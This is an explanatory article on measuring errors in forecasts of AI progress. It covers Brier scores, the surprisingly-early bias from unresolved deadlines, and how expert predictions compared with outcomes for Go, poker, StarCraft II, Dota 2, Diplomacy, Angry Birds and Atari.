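# Forecasters' underestimation of deep learning progress since 2016

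## How an error in a forecast of AI progress is measured

Since the 1950s, researchers, companies and professional forecasters have predicted when advances in artificial intelligence (AI) would happen. Governments and funders plan around these predictions, so consistent errors in one direction would matter. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

Deep learning is a way of building AI systems by training them instead of writing out rules. Engineers run examples through a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. After each batch of examples, a procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. Today's image recognisers, translation programs and chatbots all work this way. Deep learning had taken over much of AI research by 2016, and that year is a good starting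 point for checking predictions about it. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a deep learning program from DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest players at the board game Go. The research group AI Impacts also surveyed machine learning researchers that year, and they gave dated probabilities for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker.

The older optimistic forecasts were about general AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of human mental work. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to take over the hardest problems of science would come in 1978. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Neither prediction came true. Muehlhauser also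 warns that later writers exaggerate the hype. Herbert Simon is often quoted as predicting in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought that human-level machines were more than fifty years off.

Some people conclude that AI forecasts tend to predict advances too early and that readers should discount today's forecasts as well. More recently, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) made a claim that points the other way, that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". If both are right, the recent errors might offset the old ones, leaving readers no reason to adjust a forecast in either direction. Settling this requires a way of scoring predictions rather than anecdotes,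 though scoring can also be misleading.

### The vocabulary

The examples in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement that something will happen, with a date and a probability | "60% that a program wins a crossword championship by 2030" |
| Milestone | A described task whose first achievement by an AI system forecasters try to date | Winning a crossword championship |
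| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items that gives each AI system a score, usually a percentage correct | 500 algebra problems; a system that solves 350 scores 70% |
| Probability distribution | A forecaster's whole spread of belief over the possible dates | 10% by 2021, 50% by 2026, 90% by 2036 |
| Percentile | The date by which the forecaster puts that percentage of the probability | The 10th percentile of the spread above is 2021 |
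| Median | The 50th percentile, a date as likely to be beaten as not; for a group, the middle member's answer | 2026 in the spread above; 2027 for a group answering 2024, 2027 and 2040 |
| Resolution | The judgment, under rules fixed beforehand, of what happened | A referee checks the championship results on 31 December 2030 and rules "yes" |
| Brier score | The mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes | Saying 80% for an event that happens costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |

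Deciding whether a forecast came true often takes judgment. In the 2016 survey, a task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year, whether or not it chose to try. But Levermore (2023), who graded the answers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, could only look for public achievements. He judged that AI systems had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a forecast date has meaning only if observers can check the target and compare one observation with the next.

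To compute a Brier score, write each outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability *p*, square the gap, and average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that doesn't scores 0. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average. Squaring the error rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

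The Brier score treats a probability that was too low the same as one that was too high by the same amount. A 10% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.81, and so does a 90% forecast for an event that does not.

### Direction and size

A forecast is too slow if it puts an event later than it happened, which underestimates progress, and too fast if it puts the event earlier, which overestimates progress.

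The size of a forecast's error is the actual waiting time divided by the forecast waiting time, both counted from the day of the forecast. If a forecaster says 10 years and the milestone arrives after 5, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster underestimated progress, and a ratio above 1 means the forecaster overestimated it. A ratio is more useful here than a difference in years because a five-year miss is a serious error in a five-year forecast but a small one in a forty-year forecast. Ratios are better averaged with the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are errors of the same size in opposite directions, so they should average to 1. Their geometric mean is 1, while their ordinary average is 1.25.

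Levermore applied much the same idea to a whole set of forecasts. He lengthened every waiting time in the 2016 survey by factors of 1.2 and 1.5, shortened them by the same factors, and recomputed the Brier score each time to see whether the researchers would have scored better with consistently later or earlier forecasts.

A single ratio below 1 is weak evidence that a group of forecasters is biased. If their forecasts are well judged, half of all milestones should arrive before the median date, and about one in five should fall outside the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, half of those on the early side. To show bias, the errors must fall mostly on one side over many milestones. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, uses the standard term "calibrated" for forecasters without such a bias, meaning that about 30% of the events they call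 30% likely happen.

### Why an unfinished record is lopsided

In the 2016 survey, researchers' median forecast for AI winning the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition, was 35 years, or 2051. A win in any earlier year shows that the forecast was too slow, but no one can show that it was too fast until 2051 has passed without a win. The median forecast for beating the best players at the computer game StarCraft was 5 years, or 2021. Levermore judged that milestone still unmet in February 2023, which makes the forecast too fast, but he could have said only that the ratio of actual to forecast time was above 1 and rising.

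If an event happens earlier than forecast, the size of the error is known at once, but if it is late, the error only shows once the forecast date passes, and its size is unknown until the event happens. Lehmann calls the result the surprisingly-early bias. When a question has a deadline, an event that happens early is immediately recorded as a "yes", while one that is not going to happen can only be recorded as a "no" at the deadline. Until then, early events are overrepresented in the record.

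Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact odds of 100,000 invented events. At every point before the last deadline had passed, this perfect forecaster appeared to have set the probabilities too low. He found the same effect in 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, as they stood in August 2024. Only 35 of them had deadlines still in the future, and all 35 had necessarily resolved "yes". Including them raised the rate at which events happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points, a small shift but one caused by under 2% of the questions. A set of AI milestones with median forecasts running to the 2040s and 2050s would have a far larger share of open deadlines.

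Suppose that in 2016 a forecaster gives a median date for each of four milestones, and a reader scores the forecasts at the end of 2026.

| Milestone | Median given in 2016 | Position at the end of 2026 | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win a crossword championship | 2024 (8 years) | Done in 2020 (4 years) | 0.5 | Too slow |
| Load any dishwasher | 2021 (5 years) | Not done | Above 2 | Too fast, by an unknown amount |
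| Design a road bridge | 2051 (35 years) | Done in 2023 (7 years) | 0.2 | Too slow |
| Compose a hit opera | 2051 (35 years) | Not done | Above 0.29 | None yet |

Lehmann scores only the forecasts whose dates have passed. Those are the crossword and the dishwasher, with one error in each direction, as a fair median should produce. The two ratios with exact values have a geometric mean of 0.32, but it is hasty to conclude from them that progress ran three times faster than forecast. Counting verdicts is slightly better, and gives two forecasts that were too slow and one that was too fast. The bridge was a real surprise, but it cannot be counted until the opera can. If the opera arrives in 2060, its ratio will be 1.26, and the final count will be two forecasts too slow and two too fast.

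Throwing away the bridge seems wasteful, and Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year instead. Suppose our forecaster had also given the chance of each milestone arriving by the end of 2026 as 60%, 80%, 10% and 10%, in the order of the table. All four forecasts could then be scored today. The probabilities add up to 1.6 expected arrivals, and 2 happened, so the forecast of the overall pace was nearly right. The Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, because the forecaster was poor at predicting which milestones would arrive.

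Some forecasts that lack yearly probabilities can still be scored before every predicted event has happened. Statisticians call an event right-censored if it has not happened by the scoring date. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows that scorers can still rank medians, percentiles and ranges fairly, provided they treat all dates after the scoring date as the same. They cannot do this for an average expected date, because it depends on how late the latest arrivals turn out to be.

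Famous surprises are a misleading test of forecasters, because forecasters will always have missed them. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with one designed to guess far too high every time. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the high guesser's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the high guesser had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. A list of AI breakthroughs that nobody saw coming is also selected by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping events by forecast instead, for example by taking every event that forecasters called 50% likely and counting how many happened.

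Errors in forecasts of general AI tilt the opposite way. Until such a machine exists, a forecast of its arrival can prove too fast but not too slow. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that 15 had already failed, all of them too fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, treats general AI as still to come at the start of 2026. On that basis, Good's 1962 guess that it would arrive in 1978 has a ratio of about 4, which is still rising.

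### Forecasts, remarks and promises

Measuring a forecast's error requires a date and a probability recorded before the event. Many of the statements people quote as AI predictions include neither.

Good guessed in 1959 that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. This is close to a forecast whose error can be measured, but he did not say how sure he was of the range. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". He was in effect saying that nobody knows, and his answer cannot be scored as a forecast because no plausible outcome could have proved him wrong.

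A company's promise of a product by a certain year differs from other forecasts because the person making it partly controls the outcome and usually wants money or staff, which are both reasons to name an early date. Armstrong and Sotala have a similar category, the plan, which claims that a given project will succeed if somebody carries it out. The AI researcher Patrick Winston recalled that when funding was scarce the field found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A promise can also help to bring about its own success. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about computer chips that the industry turned into a timetable. A missed promise therefore reflects both the company's judgment and its incentives, and the two can't be cleanly separated.

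A general feeling that something is hard can't be scored as a forecast. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called the next step in machine translation "a rather formidable one" that might take some time. He may well have had a date in mind, but he didn't give one to check his statement against. People who are astonished by a new system often remember having had a forecast when they only had a feeling that the task was hard.

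When researchers turn loose statements into dates, the result depends on their method. Armstrong and Sotala took the midpoint whenever a predictor gave a range. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reworks the same collection and points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be dated fifty years apart under that method, though the speakers probably meant much the same. The dataset instead records the earliest year by which a statement implies AI is more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implies AI is less likely than not.

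People who volunteer predictions tend to have something exciting to announce. In one dataset, surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements from similar people, although about half of the surveys showed no gap. Public predictions made before 1980 seem to give unusually early dates, but AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that a larger survey from the period does not.

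Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly reported in 2012 that experts' predicted dates for human-level AI looked just like those of non-experts, and the claim was often repeated. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had reached the prediction rather than whether that person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed with her. Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding in 2026 without the correction.

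## What Go experts expected before AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional player on the full board without a handicap, which no program had done before. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) called this "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away" in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. If experts did expect this, their error was large, but there are few dated predictions to check the claim against.

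### Why Go was hard for computers

A chess program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on. It then scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best one the opponent can't prevent. Go has far more positions to search. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so there are roughly 10^360 possible games of Go and 10^123 of chess. Go positions are also hard to score. Adding up the value of the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead in chess, but Go stones are all alike, and each stone's value depends on the rest of the board.

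Around 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids the scoring problem by playing random games. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, describe the steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves examined so far to a position at the edge of the search.
2. Play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the record of every position along the path.
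4. Add a new position to the search and repeat.

If 73% of random games after move A end in a win, compared with 54% after move B, A is probably better. The program simulates more games from the promising moves, so it looks further ahead there.

Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player puts on the board before the game. One stone is worth about one amateur rank, or dan. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with roughly half of the gain coming from faster hardware. The improvement was uneven. In a yearly contest against strong teenage players, the handicap the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not fall over a separate three-year period. Between 2009 and 2013, the program Zen gained close to one dan a year on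 KGS, a public Go server.

From about 2000 to 2006, extra processing power made little difference to Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, and it became useful again only with the new search method. By mid-2014 the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap. Schaeffer and colleagues took this to mean that it played like a very strong amateur.

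### What people predicted

In October 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the designers of the chess computer Deep Blue, predicted a "world-champion-level Go machine" within ten years. Hsu's *Cracking Go* (2007) proposed to build it by brute force, examining huge numbers of positions as Deep Blue had done. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in programs' strength and concluded that they would overtake the best humans in four years. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that this would take perhaps ten years. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said it would take five years at most.

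The wait until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016 gives a rough score for each.

| Prediction | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 2007 | Within 10 years | 8.4 years | Correct |
| Yamashita, 2011 | 4 years | About 5 years | Slightly too fast (ratio about 1.25) |
| Coulom, 2014 | About 10 years | 1.8 years | Too slow (ratio 0.18) |
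| Bowling, 2015 | At most 5 years | About 1 year | Correct |

Hsu predicted the date correctly, but AlphaGo did not use the method he expected. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against its first professional opponent than Deep Blue had in its match against the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

Other statements from before 2016 gave no date for their predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "our AIs will eventually perform as well as Go's human grand masters". At a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's first win, specialists in game AI generally agreed that Google or another large organisation could speed up progress in Go if it made a concerted effort. They were right, but they had not predicted that anyone would make that effort.

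After the event, Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian Magazine that he hadn't expected the result for "about between five and ten years". Silver and colleagues' "at least a decade" is also a later recollection of what people had believed. They cite three earlier works for it, the same three they cite elsewhere for Go's difficulty, but they name no forecaster and give no probability.

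Four of these eight statements were dated predictions made before the event, and the other four were remarks or recollections. None included a probability, so none is a complete forecast. Of the dated predictions, only Coulom's was much too slow, and it seems to have been exaggerated in later accounts. A writer at Big Think, summarising the *Wired* article, reported that "Experts predict" computer dominance in Go "remains at least 10 years out".

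The accurate predictions also call for some caution. Yamashita's and Bowling's both come from *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a March 2016 essay in which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that AlphaGo should not have been such a surprise. That argument gave him a reason to remember the people who had been right, and he reported Bowling's answer only after AlphaGo's first win. He also knew of no rigorous survey of experts about the future of computer Go, so the typical expert's view in 2014 is unknown.

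### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search but used two neural networks to guide it. The policy network takes a position and gives a probability to each legal move, so the search can ignore most of the 250 or so options. The DeepMind team trained it on 30 million positions from games on KGS until it predicted the human player's next move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. The team then had the network play older versions of itself and adjusted its weights towards the moves that led to wins. Without any search, the resulting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11%.

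The value network estimates who will win from a given position, a kind of scoring that people had thought impossible in Go. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. AlphaGo's search averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. This mixture won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two.

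From 5 to 9 October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, and won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less thinking time. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Schaeffer called AlphaGo's method "a huge leap forward".

When the match against Lee Sedol was announced, Lee said he was confident of winning (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). The day before the match, Brundage published a projection based on DeepMind's measurements of how AlphaGo's strength grew with more hardware at two seconds per move. He extended that line to the equivalent of about five minutes per move and got a rating of around 3500, about the same as Lee's. DeepMind had also been improving the program since October, so he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" but did not give a probability. AlphaGo won 4–1 (RealKM,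 *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

### How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

Brundage argued that AlphaGo looked less sudden if one accounts for the resources behind it. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the earlier Go programs, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more computing power than any earlier Go program was reported to use. Other programs had also begun to improve quickly with neural networks before AlphaGo was announced, including Facebook's darkfmcts3, which had risen two to three dan in a few months.

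Grace's figure of one stone a year gives a rough estimate of when programs would have matched AlphaGo's opponents. On computer-go.info's scale, a 9-dan professional equals a 9-dan amateur, a 2-dan professional equals an amateur of 6⅔ dan, and a four-stone handicap is worth three and a half stones. If the professional who lost to Crazy Stone was 9-dan, Crazy Stone was at least about 5½ dan in July 2014. At one stone a year, programs would have reached Fan Hui's level around September 2015 and Lee Sedol's around the start of 2018. AlphaGo beat Fan almost exactly on schedule and Lee nearly two years early.

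Comparing AlphaGo with other programs makes its lead look larger. The single-machine version gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and won 77% of their games, which puts it about four and a half stones ahead. At the old rate, that is more than four years of progress. Both estimates are crude, because one is based on a single handicap result and the other on games with only five seconds per move. Neither is close to ten years, though, and Brundage acknowledged that the win was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule".

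Hardware explains a good part of the lead. Go programmers use Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players gives the stronger one's chance of winning, and a gap of about 230 points corresponds to one dan. AlphaGo's rating rose from around 2200 with one GPU to well over 3000 in the largest versions, a gain of about 800 points, or three and a half dan. That is at least 100 points for each doubling of GPUs, roughly the gain Grace had found for much older programs. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) also concludes from DeepMind's data that exponential growth in hardware gave only roughly linear growth in rating.

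Brundage's claim that AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen is less convincing. The DeepMind team gave that version two seconds per move and its rivals five, so the comparison understates AlphaGo's strength. Computing power also helps only when a program can use it, and Go programs before 2006 could not. The policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi without any search, and that gain came from how the network had learned to play.

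Yamashita's 2011 trend line came within a year of the right answer, while Coulom, who knew the programs as well as anyone, was off by a factor of five. His guess would have been more reasonable if only individuals and small teams had kept working on Go. He may have erred partly because he didn't foresee who would work on the problem and how much they would spend, which is hard to forecast from the history of the programs alone.

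### Winning with a human amount of practice

In May and June 2016, soon after the Lee match, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers about a harder version of the task, in which a program had to beat the top players after practising on no more games than they had played themselves. The survey noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 in his life, so a program would have to learn from about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo had.

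Answers depended heavily on how the survey worded the question. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of success gave a median of 8.5 years, or the end of 2024. Those asked for the chance of success within a fixed number of years gave medians of only 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined all 42 people's answers into a median of 17.6 years, or early 2034.

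No laboratory appears to have announced a program that meets this condition. If none could build one, the 8.5-year median was too fast, and its ratio is already above 1.2, while the combined median can't be called too fast until 2034. But the survey question was about what laboratories could do, whether or not they tried, and they have had little reason to try since their programs became able to beat everyone by practicing without limit.

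Coulom underestimated how well a program could play after many millions of practice games on a large amount of hardware. There is no sign that researchers also underestimated how quickly a program could learn Go from as few games as a person plays, and one of their two median forecasts may have been too optimistic.

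## Expected and actual dates for poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

By May 2017 AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players in the world, and the remaining argument was about how much practice it had needed. Results in other games were harder to judge. A program might beat a strong professional but lose to the champion, win on only one map, or win because it gives commands faster than a human can. Whether such play counts as superhuman depends on which of these conditions a grader overlooks, so the same forecast can be too late under one definition and too early under another.

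The 2016 survey is the best source of forecasts for these games. Levermore graded the answers given as a number of years. Grace and colleagues combined those with the answers given as probabilities, which moved each median by less than two years for poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds and Atari, and by 2.4 years for playing an unfamiliar computer game.

### Poker

Each poker player holds cards that the others can't see, so a program can't simply search ahead from a known position as it can in chess. In the survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when a program could "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker", a yearly series of tournaments. The median researcher gave a 10% chance within one year, 50% within three and 90% within five and a half. Grace and colleagues' combined median was 3.6 years.

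In January 2017, about seven months after the survey, Carnegie Mellon University's program Libratus beat four top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with no cap on bets (Mantic's *What is the next major competitive sport* lists it among AI's landmark wins). DeepStack, from a team led by the University of Alberta, also beat professionals in results published that year. If these wins count, the forecast was much too slow, with a ratio of about 0.2. But both programs played one opponent at a time. Two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss have a strategy that can't lose on average against any opponent, and both programs approximated it. That guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players, and World Series tables usually seat nine or ten.

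Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat elite professionals at six-player tables in 2019. One of them was Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series main event in 2000. Pluribus's win came three years after the survey, exactly the median forecast, and Levermore judged the milestone met. Grace (2020) was less sure in *Atari early*, because the World Series includes versions of poker that Pluribus did not play. One reader replied that only the main event matters, which is Texas hold'em. Another pointed out that a tournament involves so much luck that an ordinary good player would sometimes win it, but would have almost no chance in the long matches researchers use to test programs. A third thought that the programs would win less than a human professional from very weak opponents, because the programs never adapt to exploit an opponent's mistakes. "On time" still seems the fairest verdict,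 since six-player poker is much closer to the World Series than a two-player match is.

### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings, all in real time. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind (2019) estimated that about 10^26 actions are legal at any moment, compared with about 250 in Go.

Professional players commented on AI's prospects but don't seem to have given dates. In MIT Technology Review's *StarCraft Pros Are Ready to Battle AI*, one player, Byun, doubted that a program could be very good at both short-term and long-term decisions. Another, Lee, thought that programs might win because they never tire and move much faster than people.

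According to the survey's full wording, given in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, the program had to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The median researcher gave a 10% chance of this by 2018, 50% by 2021 and 90% by 2026. Only 24 people answered, the fewest for any of the 32 tasks. The video requirement affects whether the task counts as achieved, but it is easy to miss because Grace and colleagues' published table cuts the sentence off before it.

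DeepMind's AlphaStar learned first from records of human games and then by playing other versions of itself. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the team kept past versions in the pool of opponents, so new versions had to keep beating old strategies. Some versions played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when it announced them and MaNa won a live rematch.

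Those wins came earlier than forecasters expected. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, 258 people forecast when a program would impressively defeat a professional, with a final median of August 2019. The question resolved over six months before that, on the day of DeepMind's announcement. This is one case from a record skewed toward early resolutions, though. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* counted 41 AI questions that asked for a date. Seven had resolved, six of them early, which the surprisingly-early bias partly explains.

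AlphaStar had several advantages in the December matches. All the games used one map and one of the game's three races, Protoss, which was not TLO's usual race. AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties instead of a picture, and it could see everything visible on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on AlphaStar, said the team had relaxed the camera rule mostly to save computation, because camera moves make a game two to three times longer. The version that lost to MaNa in January had to move a camera.

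Critics complained most about speed. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* reports that AlphaStar had a 350-millisecond delay and averaged 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which makes it look slower than its opponents. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that many of the professionals' fastest bursts were repeated key presses that did little, while AlphaStar saved its bursts for combat. To win a game against MaNa, it needed at least one five-second stretch of fighting at nearly 500 precise actions per minute. Korzekwa looked at 15 games between professionals and could not confirm that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he found it hard to separate useful actions from idle ones.

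DeepMind then entered a version with a camera view and a lower speed limit in the European online rankings, where most opponents did not know they were facing a program. That October, Kahn (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2* that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the rank for the top 200 players in a region, and placed above 99.8% of players. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* claims that AlphaStar "dominates" one-on-one competition, which overstates this result because the remaining 0.2% includes the players the forecasters' survey question was about.

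Levermore at first graded the milestone as met, but changed his mind after a reader objected in the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of his analysis. He decided that "the best human players" meant the very best and not professionals in general. AlphaStar had won two out of three games against Serral, a top player, but only with heavy restrictions on Serral. Another reader thought either grade was reasonable, since DeepMind had slowed AlphaStar down on purpose and could probably have trained a second network to turn the video into the list of units. This argument has some force, because the question set no speed limit and asked only what a laboratory could do within a year. But nobody has publicly shown such a program beating the champions.

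There has been little progress towards the milestone since then. The Metaculus question *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) reached its deadline of 30 November 2023 without a win. The 2023 edition of the researcher survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), still included the StarCraft task. *JEV-Star* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6, planning for a separate controller program, twice beat the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. AlphaStar had learned to beat the hardest built-in opponent by November 2018.

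The survey's median of 2021 was too early, and its 90% date, 2026, has also arrived. Forecasts in Korzekwa's informal poll in early 2019 were too early as well. Among the twenty colleagues and acquaintances who gave useful answers, the median forecast was two years until a program that saw only the screen and moved at human speed would be clearly better than the best players. They had just watched AlphaStar win ten games out of eleven, and they seem to have assumed that DeepMind would keep working until its program was clearly superior.

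### Dota 2 and Diplomacy

Dota 2 is a real-time game between two teams of five players, each controlling a hero chosen from more than 100. OpenAI (2018) reported that its program, OpenAI Five, beat a team of former professionals and other very strong players in August 2018. OpenAI had presented the match beforehand as a test of whether it had "any hope" of reaching top professional level by The International, the game's championship, later that month.

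Forecasters were much more confident, giving OpenAI Five an 89% chance of winning most of its matches at the championship (Metaculus, *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*) and a 69% chance of winning the first (Metaculus, *Will OpenAI Five win the first of its DotA 2 matches*). It lost both its games. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.79 and 0.48, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored, but the questions are so closely related that this is little more than one error. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the opponents were much better than those earlier in the month, a third party had chosen the heroes, and OpenAI had dropped the last major restriction on normal play. The program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

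In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the 2018 champions, about eight months after forecasters had expected it to beat teams of that level. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, noted that OG was by then rated only about 11th in the world, though he thought that with more training the program could beat higher-ranked teams too. The match was limited to a pool of 17 heroes, so it did not show that a program could play the full game at that level. Apart from the Metaculus questions, dated forecasts about Dota 2 are scarce.

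Dated forecasts are scarce for Diplomacy too. In this board game, seven players negotiate alliances and then move their armies at the same time, so a good player has to persuade people as well as plan. In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, which combined a language model for the negotiations with a planning program. It finished in the top tenth of players in an online league, which is a strong result but not a superhuman one.

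The only dated forecast came from a Metaculus question, *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022), which had opened four months earlier and does not close until 2040. The median forecast was November 2026, with the middle half of the probability between September 2025 and September 2028. It is not yet clear whether that forecast is too early or too late.

### Angry Birds and Atari

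Three other items in the 2016 survey concern simpler games. In one, a program had to beat the best human players on new levels of Angry Birds, a game in which the player knocks down towers of blocks with a catapult. The other two used old Atari console games. In one of these, a program had to outperform professional game testers on every game without game-specific knowledge. In the other, it had to outperform human novices on half the games after only 20 minutes of practice.

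Researchers expected Angry Birds to be among the first milestones reached, with a median forecast of four years and a 90% chance within six. Levermore found it still unmet in February 2023, and after the end of that year the median forecast on Metaculus was still May 2026. Levermore also judged the 20-minute Atari task unmet, although the researchers' median forecast for it was five years.

Whether the forecast for the full set of Atari games was much too slow depends on who grades it. The median forecast was ten years, with only a 10% chance of success within five. In 2020, less than four years after the survey, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard benchmark. There are hundreds of Atari games, but *Atari early* argues that these 57 are a fair sample, because the benchmark's creators picked 50 of them at random from 123 eligible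 titles. A program that can play all 57 could therefore probably learn the others with little extra work. Levermore nevertheless graded the task as unmet in 2023.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when a second group of researchers was surveyed in 2019, the combined median date for Angry Birds moved later, from 2019 to 2021, and the one for all Atari games moved earlier, from 2025 to 2023.

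| Milestone | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker: good enough to win the World Series | 2019 (2016 survey) | Pluribus won at six-player tables in 2019 | On time |
| StarCraft II: impressive defeat of a professional | August 2019 (Metaculus) | AlphaStar's wins, announced January 2019 | Too slow |
| StarCraft II: beat the best players from video | 2021 (2016 survey) | No public success | Too fast (ratio above 2) |
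| Dota 2: win most matches at the 2018 championship | 89% (Metaculus) | Lost both games | Too fast |
| Diplomacy: superhuman play | November 2026 (Metaculus) | Cicero reached the top tenth of a league in 2022 | None yet |
| Angry Birds: beat the best players on new levels | 2020 (2016 survey) | Still open after 2023 | Too fast (ratio above 1.8) |
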